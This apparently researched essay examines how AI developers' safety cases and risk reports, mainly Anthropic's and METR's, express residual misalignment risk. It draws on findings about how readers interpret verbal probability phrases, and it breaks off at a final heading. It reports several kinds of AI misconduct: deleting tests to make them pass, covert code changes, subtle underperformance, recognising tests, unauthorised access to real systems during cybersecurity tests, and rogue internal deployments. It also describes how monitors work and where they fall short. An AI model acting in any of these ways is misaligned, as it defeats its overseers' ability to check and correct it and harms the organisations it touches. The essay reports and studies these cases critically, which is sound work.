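# How safety cases should express residual risk to decision makers without technical training

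## What is a safety case, and who must act on the risk it leaves?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and military equipment, and since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some risk remains after every safeguard is in place, and a person or body with authority has to accept or refuse it. For frontier AI, that decision maker may be a chief executive, a board of directors or a regulator. Many of them cannot check the technical argument themselves, so they depend on how its writers describe the remaining risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems: there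 is little guidance on how to present a risk estimate so that it helps with a decision and still reflects the uncertainty behind it.

### The parts of a safety case

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), an explainer from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks a safety case into three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. Other safety paperwork often lacks the argument. A folder of test results is not a safety case, because somebody still has to explain why those results are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the case must state its scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

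Their own sketch makes a good example. A developer wants to offer an AI system to anyone with a free online account.

- **Claim:** the chance that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people is below 1 in 10 million per year.
- **Argument:** the system is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. Experts have named the abilities it would need, and it does not have them.
- **Evidence:** test results, the record of the expert consultation, and a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses).

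The scope covers this form of access with these safeguards, and it allows for about a year of improvement from better prompting and tools. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not say that such a case would be sufficient. Its weak point is the step from evidence that is largely about test scores to a claim about deaths per year, and nearly all of the argument depends on that step.

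Normally, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and the decision maker then approves it or sends it back.

### From reactors to AI

Safety cases began in the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). As part of a move away from detailed design rules, the regulator set a goal, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue that the plant met it. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Aviation and defence adopted them too, and a UK defence standard supplies one of the most cited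 definitions. Safety cases have critics, and the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed how they can become mere paperwork.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases in AI to early papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, object that AI developers mostly examine a finished model and infer that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is one step among many.

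That objection matters to whoever has to accept the remaining risk, because "we looked and found nothing" is strong evidence only if the search was thorough. The institute's own researchers concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. For now, decision makers often receive a similar kind of document instead, such as *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concluded that a certain risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

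### Why somebody has to accept the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied all its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes it as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". If a filter blocks most requests for help with building a weapon, the residual risk includes the requests that get past it and the dangers nobody thought to filter.

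Tests can help estimate how large this risk is, but they can't determine how much of it is tolerable, because that depends on what the system is good for, who would suffer the harm and what the alternatives are. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety engineers commonly sort risks into three bands: those nobody could justify, those low enough to accept without further work, and those in between, which the developer should reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. Somebody has to choose where to draw the lines between the bands and answer for that choice. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company.

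Frontier AI developers still set many of these limits themselves. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, staff consider the scale and probability of harm, add a safety margin, and do not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. They also record why they found the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that judgment. Anthropic has committed to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

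### Who decides, and what they can decide

**Executives** have the widest powers. They can approve, refuse or delay a release, demand more safeguards, or order a new test. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects that recommendation. Executives are also responsible for the company's revenue, which is one reason this list includes other decision makers.

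**Directors** usually get involved later and see less. Company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board on the safety evaluations for major releases, and OpenAI says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Its chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members OpenAI named when it made the committee independent included a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony, so a report to the committee has to serve both an expert and people with different training. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain mitigations in place, but would not say whether it had ever had to halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, Kolter later testified in court that the committee had used its power to delay.

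Anthropic's directors have a narrower role. They receive each risk report after the executives have approved it. Their own approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Such an argument is roughly that the danger is high, but other companies' systems already create most of it.

At Anthropic, the **trustees** of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the same reports as the board and must also approve any decision that relies on marginal risk. Since April 2026, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). The policy gives the trust no veto over an ordinary release, but being able to request a review is still a considerable power for people who cannot audit the argument themselves.

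**Regulators** in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before they license a facility. Buhl and colleagues describe weaker arrangements that could suit AI. A regulator might collect safety cases only to learn from them, use them to judge whether a developer has met its duty to manage risk, or review one after an accident to decide whether the developer was negligent.

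**Legislators** decide which harms count, what developers must report and whether a regulator may stop a release, but they do not normally rule on single systems. Their definitions shape what everybody else reads. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers, among other risks, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

**Customers** can decline or delay a purchase, or limit what a system may access on their own premises. A large customer can also require a safety case, as the UK Ministry of Defence does for all the equipment it acquires.

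Two examples of such decisions are from September 2026. At the start of the month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and would need stronger safeguards for release, which amounts to approval with conditions. Four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it was refusing to release a newer model, Astra 6.1, because internal tests had shown that the model did not meet safety standards (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026).

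Few of these people outside the company could rerun a test, and it gets harder the further they are from the laboratory. Directors and trustees rely heavily on what managers tell them. Regulators learn things later than developers do, and Buhl and colleagues note that some of what developers know is hard to write down. Customers generally see a public version. Anthropic may remove material from its public reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, though it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists.

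Even executives with full access find it hard to tell whether the tests brought out everything the system can do. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Some models may also have performed differently because they were being tested.

### Misalignment and monitoring

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users would not approve of. This does not require malice or consciousness. For example, a programming assistant told to make a failing test pass may delete the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe more serious cases from high-stakes simulations, in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These simulations show that models can behave in such ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary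 work.

Anthropic's policy is concerned with a more serious form of misalignment. AI systems now do much of the work inside AI companies, and a misaligned one might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence that people use to judge its safety. This makes misalignment hard to address in a safety case. Unlike a bridge, an AI system may recognise when it is being inspected and behave differently. OpenAI's framework lists the ability to recognise an inspection, along with the ability to underperform subtly when instructed to, in the lowest of its three tiers for loss of control.

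Developers therefore monitor their systems after testing, which means that a person or a program examines each system's activity and flags anything that looks harmful. There is usually too much activity for people to read, so a second AI system reads most of it. Anthropic has outlined a design in which a small, cheap model scans the activity and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines monitoring with alignment tests and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to contain a model during research.

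The protection a monitor gives depends on its monitoring coverage, which is the share of a system's activity it examines, and its detection rate, which is the share of harmful episodes it flags among those it examines. A monitor can miss most harmful episodes if either figure is low, so a decision maker who learns only one of them cannot tell how much harm gets through.

### Likelihood, severity and confidence

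A reader deciding whether to accept a risk needs to know how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how strongly the evidence supports those estimates. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues use, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the sketch above follows it by giving a yearly chance and a number of deaths. The strength of the evidence, or confidence, is more easily left out. Ziosi and colleagues quote a sample entry from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Someone who read only that entry would not know whether "unlikely" was based on years of records or on a discussion in a meeting.

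Confidence in a risk estimate can change even when the estimate does not. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". Under its procedure for handling low confidence, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

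In an invented example, a bank is choosing between two AI agents to manage its customer records. It fears that an agent will delete a customer's records without permission, and both suppliers estimate the chance at 1 in 10,000 tasks. The first supplier's agent has completed 300,000 tasks at a similar bank and made 30 such deletions. If the work is comparable, that record puts the true rate between about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 7,000 (a 95% interval). The second supplier's estimate is its engineers' best guess, made after 200 test tasks with no such deletions. Those tests are weak evidence for the estimate, because an agent that deleted records once in every 67 tasks, 150 times the estimated rate, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 200 tasks without a deletion.

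At a million tasks a year, both estimates imply about 100 deletions. For the first agent, the bank can decide whether to accept that many. For the second, the tests are also compatible with close to 15,000 deletions, so the bank would do better to wait until the supplier has tested it on many more tasks, or to let it read records but block it from deleting them.

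## How do AI developers now describe residual misalignment risk?

Anthropic has rated the misalignment risk of its own models several times since October 2025, each time with a phrase rather than a number. Its rating has gone from "very low" to "low", but the company also changed what it was rating. Other developers mostly report whether a model has reached a certain level of capability, and then whether they consider its safeguards good enough.

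### Anthropic's labels

| Date | Main models assessed | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "very low", corrected from "low" in the summary |
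| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

None of these labels has a numerical meaning. The closest thing to a definition of the first, "very low but not negligible", is in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports. METR took the label to mean that the models posed no "significant risk" of autonomous actions that would "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. The word "significant" doesn't tell readers how large the risk is either.

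Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) came closer to defining its terms by describing two situations. It called serious harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, and "highly plausible" if models worked like senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 seems to have been somewhere in between. In April, Anthropic kept the first description but replaced "highly plausible" with a statement that the impact "would be higher", which removed the upper end of this rough scale.

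Both reports contain one number. Anthropic is most concerned about model behaviour that greatly increases the chance of a later disaster, and its example is an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe". This increase is relative, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 would become 1.5 in 1,000, and a chance of 1 in 10 would become 1.5 in 10. The figure also describes how bad the outcome would be and doesn't show how likely a "very low" risk is.

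The risk labels were steady until February, a little higher in April and higher again in August, but part of this movement may come from changes in the reports' scope. The February report included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, while Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, excluded honest mistakes. The February report examined eight ways in which a model could cause the harm, including sabotage inside other AI companies and inside governments. The April report dropped those two because only a small set of outside customers could use Mythos Preview, and the August report restored them. The April report also replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes." Some of these changes would tend to lower a rating and others would tend to raise it.

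Small changes in wording also matter within a single report. In April, Anthropic wrote that it saw "an achievable path to significant improvement". Three days after publication, it clarified that the relevant sections referred to failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks. Someone who read the report before then could easily have come away more hopeful about later models than Anthropic intended.

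The word "absolute" may also mislead readers. Anthropic distinguishes the marginal risk of its own systems from "absolute" risk, which it defines as the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. In medicine and statistics, an absolute risk is the chance of a harm in a stated population or period. The February summary gives each danger one label, without indicating whether the label refers to marginal or industry-wide risk.

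### Two meanings of "low"

A table in the February report rates the risk from misalignment and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", from automated research as "very low", and from new kinds of weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Directly below the table, Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", using "low" as a general word for all four ratings. By August, "low" was a specific grade, one step above "very low". A director who remembered the February sentence and then saw the August rating could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed.

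Secondhand reports of the rating also tend to omit the word "very". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible". An AI-written news digest, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, made the same change. Six months later, Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low". This probably confused readers who remembered the February article, which had already described the risk as low.

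A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated misalignment risk "very low" in the body but "low" in the executive summary. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary to match the body.

Before the correction, a director who read only the summary would have believed that the risk had gone up a grade since April. They might have asked what had gone wrong, or demanded more safeguards before approving the models. They would have had no reason to suspect an error, because "low" is a believable rating. The mistake at least overstated the risk rather than understating it. But when Anthropic did raise the rating to "low" in August, a director who had kept the uncorrected summary would have seen the same word twice and missed the increase. A numerical range beside the word would probably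 have made the mismatch easier for both writers and readers to notice.

### Why the label rose in August

The misalignment rating in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to July 15, depends on eight claims, most of which use probability phrases. According to the report, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that people use to judge them. They are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in a wide range of situations. If they did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

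Commentator thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. Anthropic reasoned that the claims could still support a "very low" rating for the dangers it had examined, but that it would choose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

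Anthropic had disclosed three such incidents on July 30. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, that search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

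The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report ten days later.

None of this was close to a catastrophe, but the incidents weaken one of the report's main premises, that Anthropic would probably notice if its models were behaving badly. As thezvi pointed out, the company noticed the first three only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

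The August label therefore rose largely because Anthropic's confidence fell. As in the example of the bank, weaker evidence may be a reason to wait for more tests, whereas a higher estimate may call for more safeguards. Readers can't tell from the word "low" which of the two applies. Anthropic had already used clearer wording in February, when it rated new kinds of weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". With a rating such as "very low, but with less confidence than in February", the board would have known what had changed.

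"Low" was also arguably the right grade even without the extra caution. In its eighth claim, Anthropic describes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model, as "low". thezvi argues that the overall rating therefore could not have been "very low", because the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. This is correct if "low" names a grade in that claim but fails if it is a general word, as in the February sentence, and readers cannot tell which Anthropic meant.

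### What METR agreed with, and why

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In early 2026 it reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). According to PulseAugur's summary, METR generally agreed that the risk was low, but cautioned that the models might have recognised the alignment tests and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

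Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

They were much less impressed by the report as an argument. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

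Summarizing this review as "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but misleading, because it leaves out why the risk is low. A board deciding whether to let a more capable model work with less supervision needs to know the reason. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, the board has some reason to expect them to work on the next model. If it is low because today's models could not do much damage, the finding becomes less reassuring as capability increases. Anthropic's own argument also relies heavily on limited capability, and the company acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

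Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's feedback. Much like a well-informed director, the reviewers could judge whether the argument was coherent but couldn't look for evidence that Anthropic had not included.

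METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026. The review covers a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public sentence agreed with the best estimate but omitted the uncertainty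 and how close the estimate was to the threshold, both of which matter to decision makers.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR also wrote its own risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16 to assess the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run inside a company without its permission or control.

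METR arranged its findings under three headings familiar from detective stories: means, motive and opportunity. In its announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR uses "means" for the harmful actions that agents could take, "motive" for why they might try, and "opportunity" for whether the company's safeguards would leave room for an attempt. According to URIBurner (2026), an automated summary of the report, the main conclusion is that agents plausibly had all three for starting a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have made one highly robust.

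Anthropic rated the risk for the same months "very low but not negligible". This rating and METR's finding could both be true, because METR was asking whether agents could start a small rogue deployment, while Anthropic was rating the chance that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. A small rogue deployment that the company discovers and shuts down within a day would count towards METR's finding and add almost nothing to Anthropic's rating. A director who received both statements without this explanation might well assume that one of them was wrong.

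Anthropic and METR also examined similar things. Anthropic's April report separately assesses whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security, which correspond roughly to motive and opportunity. It then combines the two assessments into one overall rating, "very low", which makes it harder for a reader to know what to ask. METR's conclusion keeps means, motive and opportunity separate, so a reader can see which part of the argument to question. For example, a director might accept that agents have the means and then ask what the company is doing about opportunity.

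METR's wording also has weaknesses. "Plausibly", like "low", expresses a probability without a number. The reference to motive may make readers imagine a plotting criminal, although the evidence is largely about agents that cheat to complete a task. According to URIBurner, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and the report analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. It also reported a detection rate of over 80% for monitors, though only in artificial scenarios. These figures are more specific than the two headline conclusions, but nobody can convert them directly into a chance of catastrophe.

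The METR report also excluded indirect undermining of human control. That category seems to overlap with some dangers in Anthropic's assessment, such as a model quietly doing poor work on safety research, so readers can't treat the report as a check on the whole of Anthropic's rating.

### How other developers word the risk

OpenAI rates a model's capability in each area at a level such as "High" or "Critical". Astra, for example, reached "Critical". OpenAI then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so decision makers receive a capability level and that judgment.

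Google DeepMind has a similar system. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", two of which concern misalignment. A model reaches the lower of these two when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without further safeguards the company could not rule out the model undermining human control. In its reports on individual models, Google states whether the model has reached each level.

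xAI did use a number. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it set a limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This is easy to check, and a director can understand it at once. But it is a score on a test, and xAI did not show how a given score relates to the chance of serious harm in use.

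These statements are generally easier to verify than Anthropic's labels, because an outsider with access to the model could repeat the capability tests or the benchmark. But they are less useful to a decision maker. A capability level describes what a model could do without safeguards, not the residual risk. OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's verdict that the safeguards are sufficient is as much a matter of judgment as "very low" is. The verdict is also either "sufficient" or "not sufficient", so a director cannot see whether a model passed easily or barely. Anthropic does at least try to say how much risk is left, and readers could see in August that its answer had changed.

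### Why developers use words

Developers seem not to put a number on the risk mainly because they have not measured most of what they would need to calculate one. For example, Anthropic screened Mythos Preview's training tasks for flaws that might teach the model to cheat. In the April report, Anthropic wrote that it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of this screening and that some flawed tasks had got through. Much of the other evidence is a matter of judgment. Anthropic's experience with earlier, apparently safe models gave it some reason to trust the new one, but it gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger. There is no standard method for converting that kind of judgment into a probability.

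Developers have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and the risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra takes part in METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. A developer that published a figure of 1 in 100,000 today would have trouble defending it against someone who preferred 1 in 1,000.

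These are good reasons to be wary of a precise figure, but weaker reasons to use undefined labels. A developer that can't tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000 is just as uncertain when it writes "very low", and the phrase makes that uncertainty harder to see. Cotra argues that companies' claims about these risks are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Anthropic's labels fit that description. If a serious incident happened next month, the company could still maintain that the risk had been "very low but not negligible", and nobody could prove it wrong.

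A developer could fix part of this without estimating probabilities by publishing an ordered list of its risk grades, stating what evidence would move a model from one grade to the next, and keeping the scope the same across reports. Anthropic's April report includes a section on observations that could change its assessment. If the company had tied such observations to named grades in advance, its directors could have checked whether the incidents disclosed in July were enough to raise the grade from "very low" to "low".

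## How do readers interpret phrases such as "unlikely" and "very low"?

Two people can agree on a phrase and still disagree widely about the chance it describes. In March 1951, an American intelligence report concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board behind the report, what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had worked on the report together and approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed.

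Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by drawing up one of the first likelihood scales. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they soon saw that the evidence could rarely support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them, so their second had five. At the low end, "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10 percentage points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned combinations such as "serious possibility".

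Some colleagues liked the scale, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on getting the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary. A colleague's survey, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### The IPCC's scale

Many organisations now have a likelihood scale. Researchers have tested few as thoroughly as that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven phrases:

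| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". A reader who sees only "unlikely" can't tell whether the chance is 30% or far smaller. The boundaries are deliberately "fuzzy", and under the guidance, authors should give a numerical range instead of a phrase when they have enough information.

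The IPCC reports confidence separately from likelihood, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high" that has no numerical meaning. On that scale, "very low" describes the strength of the evidence. Anthropic uses the same words to grade risk, so a director who knows the IPCC's usage could misread a "very low" risk as a statement about the evidence.

### Do readers follow the scale?

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range printed beside each probability phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range that fell within the IPCC's.

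Among people who saw no printed ranges, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as below 10%. Printed ranges lowered the medians to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". They also reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

The table of definitions helped much less. When Budescu and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest values that "very unlikely" could mean, only 7.5% of people with the table gave a range that fell within the IPCC's, compared with 4.6% of people without it.

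Some of this confusion may have come from the test sentences. The researchers rewrote four sentences to get enough examples of the negative phrases, and three then had double negatives. One stated that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the second negative could have given the probability of the wrong event.

A much larger survey, which the same team and a fourth researcher published in 2014, had a similar result. It covered 24 countries and 17 languages and obtained almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table or with the range printed beside each phrase. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that agreed with the IPCC's definitions:

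| Phrase | Table available | Range printed beside phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Printing the correct range next to each phrase roughly doubled agreement on the two "very" phrases and made readings more similar across languages, which matters to a developer who reports to regulators in several countries. But even with the range printed, about two-thirds of the estimates for "very unlikely" were wrong.

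The table probably did so little because hardly anyone looked at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in the 2014 survey opened it only about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues ran their own experiment with 924 members of the public, who read sentences from American intelligence reports. The ranges on the American intelligence scale don't overlap, so "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. The share of best estimates within the official range was 59% with no guidance, 64% with a clickable table, 65% with a pop-up that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the phrase, and 82% with the range printed in brackets. Fewer than half of the people who had the table ever opened it, despite a clearly marked link.

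Agreement was much higher in these experiments than in the IPCC studies, even without guidance. Wintle and colleagues think this is partly because the intelligence scale is less confusing. The scale is also closer to how people already use the words. The participants had signed up to hear about a research project, so they may also have been unusually attentive. Still, printed ranges worked best in all three experiments. If a developer defines "very low" only in an appendix, many directors will probably never see the definition.

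### Why readings drift towards 50%

In every sample of the 2014 survey, readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They assigned too low a probability to "very likely" and too high a probability to "very unlikely".

Readers' interpretations of these phrases average higher than intended partly because there is more room to err upward. If a phrase means 5%, a reader can underestimate it by at most five percentage points but can overestimate it by up to 95. If nine readers take it to mean 5% and a tenth takes it to mean 80%, their average is 12.5%. But a few high answers would barely change the median, and the median for "very unlikely" was 33% in the 2009 experiment, so this can't be the whole explanation.

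Readers also seem to use the phrases more loosely than the scale's authors do. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) notes that people tend to discount what they are told about probabilities. Prior beliefs matter too, since somebody who doubts climate science may not accept that its authors are as sure as they claim. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers strayed less from the intended meaning when they saw both ends of a range, as in "0–33%", than when they saw only "<33%".

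In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers interpreted only the phrases containing "very" as closer to 50% than the intelligence scale's ranges. They interpreted "unlikely" and "likely" as further from 50%. This is a problem for safety cases, which need readers to understand the phrases at the ends of the scale.

An error of a few percentage points also distorts a small probability much more than a large one. If a developer writes "very unlikely" for a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a director reads it as 17% (the median in the 2009 experiment, even with ranges printed), the director's estimate is 170 times too high. Reading an 80% chance as 63%, an error of about the same size in percentage points, would make the estimate only about a fifth too low.

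### Worse outcomes change the number

Readers may infer different probabilities from the same phrase depending on how severe the outcome is. This is hard to test because severe outcomes are usually rarer, and readers who know this may choose a lower number for that reason. Harris and Corner (2011, cited by Wintle and colleagues) varied the severity of an environmental harm without changing how common it was. Readers inferred a higher probability from the same phrase when the harm was more severe.

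According to Budescu and colleagues, Patt and Schrag concluded in 2003 that writers and readers interpret probability words differently, in ways that depend on the severity of the event, and that this may lead the public to underestimate the risks in IPCC reports. One possible reason is that people often use stronger words for worse dangers, so listeners learn to tone them down. If an IPCC author follows the fixed scale and doesn't strengthen the wording, readers who still tone it down will underestimate the probability.

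Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that readers may interpret a probability phrase differently depending on how severe the outcome is. Authors who use a fixed scale of phrases have no way to correct for this, and neither do developers who use fixed labels. If "low" describes both the chance that an agent deletes a file and the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe, a board may well read it as two different probabilities, and the developer can't be sure which will seem larger.

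### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

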